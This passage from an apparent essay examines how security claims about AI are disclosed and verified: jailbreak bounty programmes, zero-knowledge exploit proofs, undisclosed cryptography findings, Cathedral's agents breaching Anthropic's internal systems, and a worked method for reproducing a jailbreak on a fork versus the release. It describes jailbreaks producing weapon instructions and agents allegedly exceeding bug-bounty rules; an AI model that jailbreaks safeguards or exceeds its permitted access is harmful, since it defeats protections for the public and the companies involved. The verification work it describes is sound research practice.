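In practice, a finder's options depend heavily on the company and the type of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes open to outsiders at the start of August 2026:

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The company must accept the applicant, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications |
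| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same risks | Similar, and participants need consent to disclose even jailbreaks that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic | Programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model | Open to anyone, unpaid, with no NDA; finders may publish once they have agreed the timing and may tell other vendors |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback button and legal form inside the product | No way to describe the method and no promise of action |
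| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No published grading rules or promise of a reply |
| Meta | None; its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | – |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the SpaceXAI address, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, and Gleave, who worked on the KataGo attack, runs FAR AI, which tests models for developers before release. Both have direct experience but also a reason to want more recognition for outside testers. Their complaint about NDAs is still convincing because they quote the programmes' own terms. A permanent NDA stops outsiders from learning whether an exploit worked, whether the company fixed it and how long that took. It may also prevent the person who found the exploit from warning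 another company whose model has the same weakness.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) supports their broader point. It observes that vendors differ widely in whether and how they acknowledge AI-specific flaws, and cites a case where even major providers were slow to respond to a report.

### Proposals, objections and legal protection

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that researchers file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. It also proposes that developers run broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and that shared infrastructure pass each report to every company it might affect.

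Part of that infrastructure has existed since July 2026, when researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a full clearinghouse that would also grade each jailbreak by a common standard, set a deadline for fixing it and publish statistics. In the meantime, they want developers to publish their grading rules and let independent experts hear appeals.

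The NCSC and the AI Security Institute were more cautious in the institute's 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*. They welcomed public programmes for reporting ways around a model's safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique identifiers. Professional Security adds that the advice drew on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to break AI agents.

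The two agencies also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be used. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong remedy because jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Even if Google is right about repairs, that is not a reason for it to refuse to receive and confirm reports. A more serious drawback of a clearinghouse is that its collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves.

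Legal risk discourages people from reporting exploits they find. Testing a model for harmful replies usually breaks its terms of use. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against security researchers who follow their rules, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme.

Any such protection needs a test of good faith. In the UK, the CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining good faith security research* drew four criteria from the replies it received, including that the researcher intends to improve security. Intent is hard to prove, but if both sides kept logs, it is easier to check what researchers did, such as how much data they opened and how soon they reported the flaw.

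### Proving an exploit without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without giving them the information that makes it true. For an exploit, the statement is:

There is an input *x* that makes program P do the forbidden thing F.

Everyone can see P and F, but only the prover knows *x*. The prover runs P on *x* and turns a record of the computation into a cryptographic proof that others can check without seeing *x*. Someone who doesn't know such an input has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

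Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) built Cheesecloth, a tool that converts real programs into statements of this kind. They used it to prove that they could trigger Heartbleed, an information leak in the encryption library OpenSSL, and a memory flaw in the media software FFmpeg. Both flaws were already public and affected only old versions, so this tested whether the method can handle large programs, not whether it can protect a real secret. To keep the proofs manageable, Cheesecloth reveals some information about which parts of the program ran, which might give an expert a hint about where to look.

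The proof applies only to the program P in the statement. If P is the researchers' fork, the proof is no evidence about the original, because the exploit *x* may work only through a change they made. The seki adversary, for example, beat only the patched KataGo, so even a valid proof of one of its wins would have been no evidence that the unpatched program was vulnerable. A verifier should therefore download the official release and check that it matches P. Since P is public, any difference will at least be visible.

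F needs the same attention. If F is "the reply contains no refusal phrase", a perfect proof could certify a jailbreak that produces nonsense.

To prove an attack on a language model, the prover has to run the model inside the proof, which requires its weights, so an outsider can't prove an attack on a hosted model whose weights are secret. With public weights the proof is possible in principle, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model. One success is also weak evidence of how often the attack works, because the prover could have tried thousands of random seeds and kept the best. To prove a success rate, the prover would first publish a hash of the exploit. The verifier would then choose the seeds, and the prover would prove how many of them led to a success.

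People have begun using these proofs to withhold research. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google kept a quantum-computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, and that the decision backfired.

### Cryptography findings that nobody outside can check

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods, exactly when they made the discoveries, or which algorithms were affected. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public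 and do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a version of the standard cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected a system in use. The AES result is legitimate even though it attacks a weakened copy, because Anthropic stated plainly which version it had attacked.

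The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) how outsiders could check claims of cryptographic attacks. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. It is harder to check a claim that an attack on AES is somewhat faster than earlier ones. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the researchers' claim.

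Outsiders cannot run any of these checks on the December findings. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected standards or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them.

The official notices of December 2 provide some support. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two of them. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some years away, though the agencies had not explained the difference. The agencies also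 referred to discoveries the companies had disclosed, which leaves open whether government staff reproduced them.

The involvement of two companies is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because "separately" could mean that they found different flaws, in which case each finding rests on one team's work. If both teams found the same flaw, each finding is good evidence for the other. The companies' decision to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, is more persuasive, because that is a lot of work to do for a result they doubt. It is reasonable to believe that the weaknesses exist, but outsiders have almost no basis for judging how bad they are.

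The companies could have offered more evidence without revealing a method. If the attack takes little enough computation, an outsider could create a new key and challenge them to break it, but that would identify the algorithm, which they evidently wanted to avoid. A panel of independent cryptographers could instead examine the work in confidence and publish only a judgement of its severity. Some such reassurance would have been useful, because rumours spread without it. Johnson describes speculation that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, two of the main methods in use, had completely failed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

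### Cathedral and Anthropic: what did the intruders reach?

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The target was a company's network rather than a model, but the case raises the same verification problem. Anthropic later closed the route, so nobody can repeat the test, and most of the remaining evidence is in private records.

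The two companies agree on the central fact. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, says that Cathedral got in through another company's business software while taking part in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. Their accounts differ on much of the rest:

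| Question | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long did it take? | Under 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break Anthropic's own software |
| What did the researchers reach? | Meeting records, pay details and internal chats about advanced models | Some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with its models, AI system code or model weights |
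| Did they follow the rules? | They kept access to data to an absolute minimum | They broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what they had done |
| What does it mean? | Ordinary business software can endanger the most advanced companies | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

The first two rows may be consistent. Twelve hours could be the time spent on the route that worked, excluding the days spent on failed attempts. That would resemble publishing only an attack's best run, and a fair report would give both figures. The two lists of data overlap only in part, but both could be accurate.

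The dispute about the rules is factual, so records could settle it. An examiner would need Cathedral's complete agent logs and the access logs of both Anthropic and the software vendor, all covering the same hours. The logs would support Cathedral if they matched its report of what the agents did, and Anthropic if they didn't.

The Post asked an outside expert, Alex Stamos, to review Cathedral's draft report. Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. His conclusions support Cathedral's view of the weakness, but a review of one side's report can't establish how far the intruders went or whether they left anything out.

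Both companies also have commercial reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells security tools. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors value the company at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies are customers. Anthropic has to persuade its own customers that their data is safe. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day. The timestamps on Anthropic's alerts and on Cathedral's report would show whether that is right.

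## Reaching a verdict, and correcting or retracting a claim

A checker seldom gets all the evidence they want, because companies keep their logs private, old versions disappear, and authors stop answering emails. The checker still has to publish a conclusion, and "true" and "false" are too crude for most claims about a victim whose code the attackers modified.

### Six possible verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
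|---|---|
| Reproduced on the deployed system | Someone outside the original team succeeds with only the access that the threat model allows, and more often than plain requests do |
| Reproduced on the unmodified release only | The attack works on the developer's own files, but it failed on the deployed system or nobody has tried it there |
| Reproduced in the fork only | An outsider gets the result on the attackers' copy, but the attack failed on the release or nobody has tried it there |
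| Caused by the modification or the harness | The success appears when the checker adds one change or bug, and disappears when the checker removes it |
| Not reproduced, although the positive control passed | The version and settings match the claim, the attack works on a victim known to be vulnerable, and the sample is large enough to detect the claimed rate |
| Undetermined | Something essential is missing, such as the old version of a hosted model or a working positive control |

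A verdict that an attack works "only" under certain conditions should come with a note on whether the attack failed outside those conditions or was never tested there. An attack that nobody has tried on the deployed system may well work on it.

"Not reproduced" is a weaker verdict than "caused by the modification", because the checker who reaches it has not found out why the original team succeeded. "Undetermined" is an acceptable final verdict, and it is more useful if the checker lists the evidence that would change it.

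Each verdict applies to one version of the attack and one version of the victim.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers claim to have broken Larkspur, an imaginary chatbot whose developer publishes the weights and runs a hosted service. They tried a jailbreak once on each of 200 harmful requests, using their own fork. Their scorer, which looks for refusal phrases, counted 124 successes (62%).

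| Check | Result | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper | 124 of 200 (62%), according to the researchers | Undetermined |
| Rerun the attack on the fork with the same scorer | 118 of 200 (59%) | Reproduced in the fork only |
| Have people read all 200 replies | 70 usable answers (35%), compared with 8 (4%) for plain requests | Reproduced in the fork only, at a lower rate |
| Run the attack on the unmodified release, after a successful positive control | 6 of 200 (3%), compared with 4 (2%) for plain requests | Still the fork only, and the researchers' changes are now the main suspect |
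| Move the changes between the two copies one at a time | One change, which cuts the system prompt short, raises the release's rate to 33%; removing it lowers the fork's to 2.5% | Caused by the modification |
| Test a revised attack that the researchers prepared on the release | An outside team gets 44 of 200 (22%) on new requests, compared with 4 (2%) for plain ones | Revised attack reproduced on the unmodified release |
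| Try the revised attack on the hosted service, after a successful positive control there | 0 of 200 | Revised attack reproduced on the unmodified release only |

A checker who stopped after the second row would have confirmed a wrong result, because the scorer had counted 48 useless replies as successes and the attack depended on a shortened system prompt. A parity test would not have revealed the dependence on the shortened prompt, because without the attack the two copies gave harmful answers at similar rates, 4% and 2%.

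A checker who stopped after the fifth row would have been right about the original attack but might have told users that the release was safe. The revised attack shows that it wasn't. This result does not change the verdict on the original attack, which remains "caused by the modification".

The researchers can now fairly claim a 22% success rate against the released weights. They should add that the attack failed in all 200 attempts on the hosted service, which puts its true success rate there below about 2%.

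### Who has to prove what

The person who makes a claim normally has to support it, and in these disputes both sides make claims. Researchers claim that a system fails, and the developer may claim that the researchers' changes caused the failure or that an update has fixed it.

The best argument for asking less of the researchers is that the developer has access they lack. The developer could often settle the question in an afternoon but may benefit if nobody does. If outsiders had to provide evidence that only the developer holds, the developer could defeat any report by ignoring it.

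Developers can answer that investigating an accusation takes far more work than making one. They can never prove that no prompt works, and a false report can damage their reputation before anyone has tested it. When the researchers have altered the victim's code, developers can add that the researchers chose to make the changes and know them best.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply at different stages. It is fairest to give each task to whoever can do it most easily. The researchers should supply the inputs, the version, the settings and a list of their changes, and they should run the revert test. If the attack survives that test, a developer who still blames the fork should have to name a specific remaining difference. The developer should also have to show that any repair works, since only the developer can compare the hosted system before and after the repair.

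How much proof is enough depends on what people will do with the verdict. Let *p* be the probability that the exploit is real, F the cost of acting on a false report, and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring the report has an expected cost of pM, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a temporary filter costs $2,000 and a missed flaw would cost $98,000, the developer should install the filter once the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 2%. A public announcement that a product is unsafe might do $400,000 of damage if it is wrong, while delaying a correct one costs $100,000, so the threshold for announcing is 80%. A developer can therefore reasonably act on a report before confirming it.

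The CVE Program, which catalogues software vulnerabilities, has written rules for similar judgements. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, require "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, not proof. The organisation best placed to assign a CVE number, often the developer, gets the first opportunity to do so. If the flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the vulnerability exists. An assigner who can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should issue a number so that people can discuss the issue under one name.

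This low threshold makes sense for a catalogue, because a mistaken entry can be corrected, but it makes an entry weak evidence that anyone has reproduced the flaw.

Several of the rules bear directly on altered victims:

- Assigners should not treat a well-documented, non-default change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. They should treat undocumented or surprising default behaviour as one.
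- They should not give numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. A private research fork would not qualify, but a fork that its makers distribute could.
- They should not usually count a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection method. A jailbreak that sometimes gets past a filter might fail this test even if everyone agrees that it works.

In the dispute over the Comet browser, both companies could have cited the first of these rules. Perplexity could have pointed to the changes SquareX's staff made by hand, and SquareX could have pointed to the hidden extensions in the default installation.

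### Chen's quantum algorithm: eight days

Disputes over security claims outside AI show how corrections work in practice. On April 10, 2024, the cryptographer Yilei Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, or LWE. Most of the encryption methods that the US standards agency NIST had chosen to resist quantum computers depend on this problem being hard. An attacker sees a grid of numbers A and a list

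y = As + e (mod q)

where *s* is a secret list of numbers and *e* is a list of small random errors. The task is to recover *s*. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would do it.

When the errors are small, Chen's algorithm needs *q* to be at least roughly *n*², where *n* is the length of the secret. Kyber, one of the methods NIST had chosen, uses a *q* of 3,329, while its *n*² is at least 262,144, so Chen stated that the algorithm did not break it. Smart (2024), in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, examined four systems and concluded that the attack appeared to apply to only one, a method for computing on encrypted data.

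Nobody had a quantum computer that could run the algorithm, so checking it meant reading a nine-step proof. In *That IACR preprint*, Aaronson (2024) reported that the experts he had asked were not ready to give a verdict, and he opened his blog to questions. A chat server for people studying the paper gained 400 members in two days. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, a NIST forum discussion started by D P (2024), some participants immediately began calculating which systems the algorithm would break. Divesh Aggarwal replied that it was more important to check first whether the result was correct.

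The early objections did not invalidate the paper. Smart found two problems with one of the conditions on the algorithm's parameters, and reported a day later that an exchange with Chen had partly resolved them. Another researcher, Omri Shmueli, posted a paper arguing that the algorithm was incorrect as written, and Chen answered that the problem was not a real obstacle.

On April 18, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step, which relied on the quantum state repeating in a regular pattern. Zhang (2025) explains in *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* that unknown offsets in the state break the pattern. Chen added a note to the paper the same day, thanking Wu and Vidick, pointing to the page with the error and stating that the main claim no longer held.

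Chen withdrew the paper's main claim but left the rest online in case its techniques proved useful. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, called the paper "basically" retracted, which is a fair description.

An error in a proof does not show that the conclusion is false. Zhang proposed a replacement for the faulty step in a paper first posted in September 2025. Its December revision depends on assumptions about the quantum state that Zhang did not fully prove for Chen's construction, so the replacement did not restore the original claim.

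### Schnorr's factoring method: a claim anyone could run

In March 2021, the respected cryptographer Claus Schnorr posted a paper on a faster way to factor large numbers. RSA encryption is secure only as long as factoring is hard. *Our Cybersecurity Foundation Is Crumbling* (2021) quotes the claim, from the summary on the paper's web page, that the result "destroyes" RSA.

This claim was much simpler to test than Chen's, because the test needed no quantum computer and anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying. Critics suggested that Schnorr factor a still-unfactored 862-bit number from a public list of RSA challenges. Publishing the factors would have been strong evidence even if he had kept the method secret.

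Léo Ducas, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, wrote a program to test the central step. The method searches for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and tries to turn them into equations that help factor the number. Ducas found that the method would need lattices of far higher dimension than Schnorr had claimed, which would make it slower than existing methods.

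This is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed reimplementation because it shows where the method falls short. In his May 20 talk, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices*, Ducas (2021) traced the general approach to a 1991 paper by Schnorr and listed his own program among the reviews of the new paper.

The public record was harder to follow than Chen's. A reader commenting on Schneier (2021), *No, RSA Is Not Broken*, noticed that the posted paper seemed to keep changing and that its text did not contain the statement about destroying RSA, which appeared in a later version. Anyone who wanted to know which version a critic had tested had to compare the files.

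### The ransomware figure: at least five months

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated April 10, 2025, attributed 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024 to groups that use AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at the company Safe Security.

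The claim grew stronger as it spread. On September 11, Sivesind (2025) reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 of about 2,800 attacks. But a criminal group that uses AI to translate its emails might still carry out its attacks without it. Even if the original figure had been right, it would not have supported the stronger claim.

The main critic was the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, he objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence, and that it included Emotet, which he said had not existed for years. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his other main argument, that companies that investigate attacks still find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Attackers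 could still be using some AI, but these findings are hard to reconcile with a claim that AI drives four-fifths of attacks.

Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that it was unclear how the researchers had determined whether AI was involved. That was the most serious fault, because nobody could repeat the classification without knowing its rules. Wu and Vidick could point to a particular step in Chen's proof, and Ducas could run Schnorr's method, but critics of the ransomware report could only argue that its total was implausible.

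MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. By then the figure had been public for at least five months. Removing the paper also made the correction less useful, because readers who follow a link from an older article learn that the paper is gone but not what was wrong with it.

### Ways to correct the record

The right form of correction depends on where the claim appeared. The table covers preprints, journals and the CVE catalogue.

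| Tool | Who issues it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| New preprint version with a change note | The authors | A result, a limit or the main claim has changed |
| Published comment | Anyone | An outsider has found an error or could not reproduce the result |
| Correction, or erratum | The journal, usually with the authors | There is an error, but the main conclusions survive |
| Expression of concern | The journal | There is a credible problem, but the evidence is incomplete or an investigation will take months |
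| Retraction | The journal | There is clear evidence that readers can't rely on the findings |
| "Disputed" tag on a CVE entry | The assigner or the CVE Program | People disagree about whether the entry describes a real vulnerability |
| Rejected CVE entry | The assigner | There is no vulnerability, or the entry duplicates another |

A change note should give the old value, the new value and the reason for the difference. The researchers who attacked KataGo narrowed their claim about the passing attack over several versions, and readers could follow the change only by comparing the figures. The medical editors' committee, cited in EditFast's *Corrections, retractions, and expressions of concern*, advises journals to publish a notice detailing the changes and to mark earlier electronic versions as out of date. It also advises them to keep retracted articles available and clearly labelled.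 The same practice would have helped readers of MIT Sloan's working paper, although it was not a journal article.

A critic can publish a comment without the authors' agreement. But the comment doesn't change the original paper, so readers of the paper may never see it.

The CVE catalogue requires a written explanation for both a rejection and a "disputed" tag. The CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode, notes that a dispute can last indefinitely. An earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allowed an assigner to publish a disputed entry even when the evidence did not prove that a vulnerability existed. A rejected entry may describe a real flaw that already has another number. Readers should therefore check the explanation before drawing a conclusion from either label.

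### When an honest bug calls for a retraction

The purpose of a retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors, according to the *Retraction guidelines* (2025) from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. The guidelines also state that unreliable findings can result from honest error, though researchers sometimes resist a retraction because they see it as an accusation of fraud. COPE's earlier *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) list miscalculation and experimental error among the grounds for retraction, but advise against retracting when the main findings are still reliable and a correction would be enough.

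For a harness bug, the editor therefore has to ask what remains of the main finding after the authors fix the bug and rerun the experiment. Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeds on 60% of requests, while plain requests succeed on 2%:

- If the rate falls to 57%, the journal should publish a correction with both figures.
- If it falls to 2%, the attack adds nothing, and the journal should retract the paper. The bug in Sabre's evaluation had a comparable effect, because it made a defence that failed completely look robust.
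- If it falls to 20%, the decision depends on what the paper set out to show. A correction is enough if the main finding was that the system is vulnerable. If the paper's main finding was that the attack beat an older one with a 40% success rate, that finding is now false.

In the last case, the journal could retract the paper and publish a revised version. According to EditFast, the medical editors' committee describes this route for honest errors that significantly change the results but leave the underlying science valid. The revised paper has to pass a new review. This route would also suit the researchers in the Larkspur example, whose original attack depended on their fork but whose revised attack works on the release.

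An attack that works only on a fork doesn't always call for a retraction. If the authors said plainly that they tested a fork, the finding is accurate and needs no correction. If they presented it as an attack on the release, and the checker has shown that their changes caused the success, the main finding is wrong, even if every number in the paper is right.

A failed reproduction is not usually enough for a retraction, because it is not clear evidence of an error, but it may justify an expression of concern. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists, as one ground for an expression of concern, a breach of journal policy that can't be resolved, such as when data that were available at publication no longer are. Lost transcripts from an attack on a hosted model could qualify if the journal required the authors to keep them.

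According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's 2025 guidelines state that slow or uncooperative authors should not delay a retraction, and that editors should publish an expression of concern if resolving a credible problem will take several months. The guidelines set no deadline for the retraction itself. Andrew Grey, who has identified many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that this is too vague and that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision.

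Grey's proposal seems reasonable for a security claim, since developers may be spending money on a repair they don't need or users may be trusting a defence that doesn't work. But much AI security research appears as preprints, which have no journal editor to enforce a deadline, so a prompt correction depends mostly on the authors, as it did with Chen.
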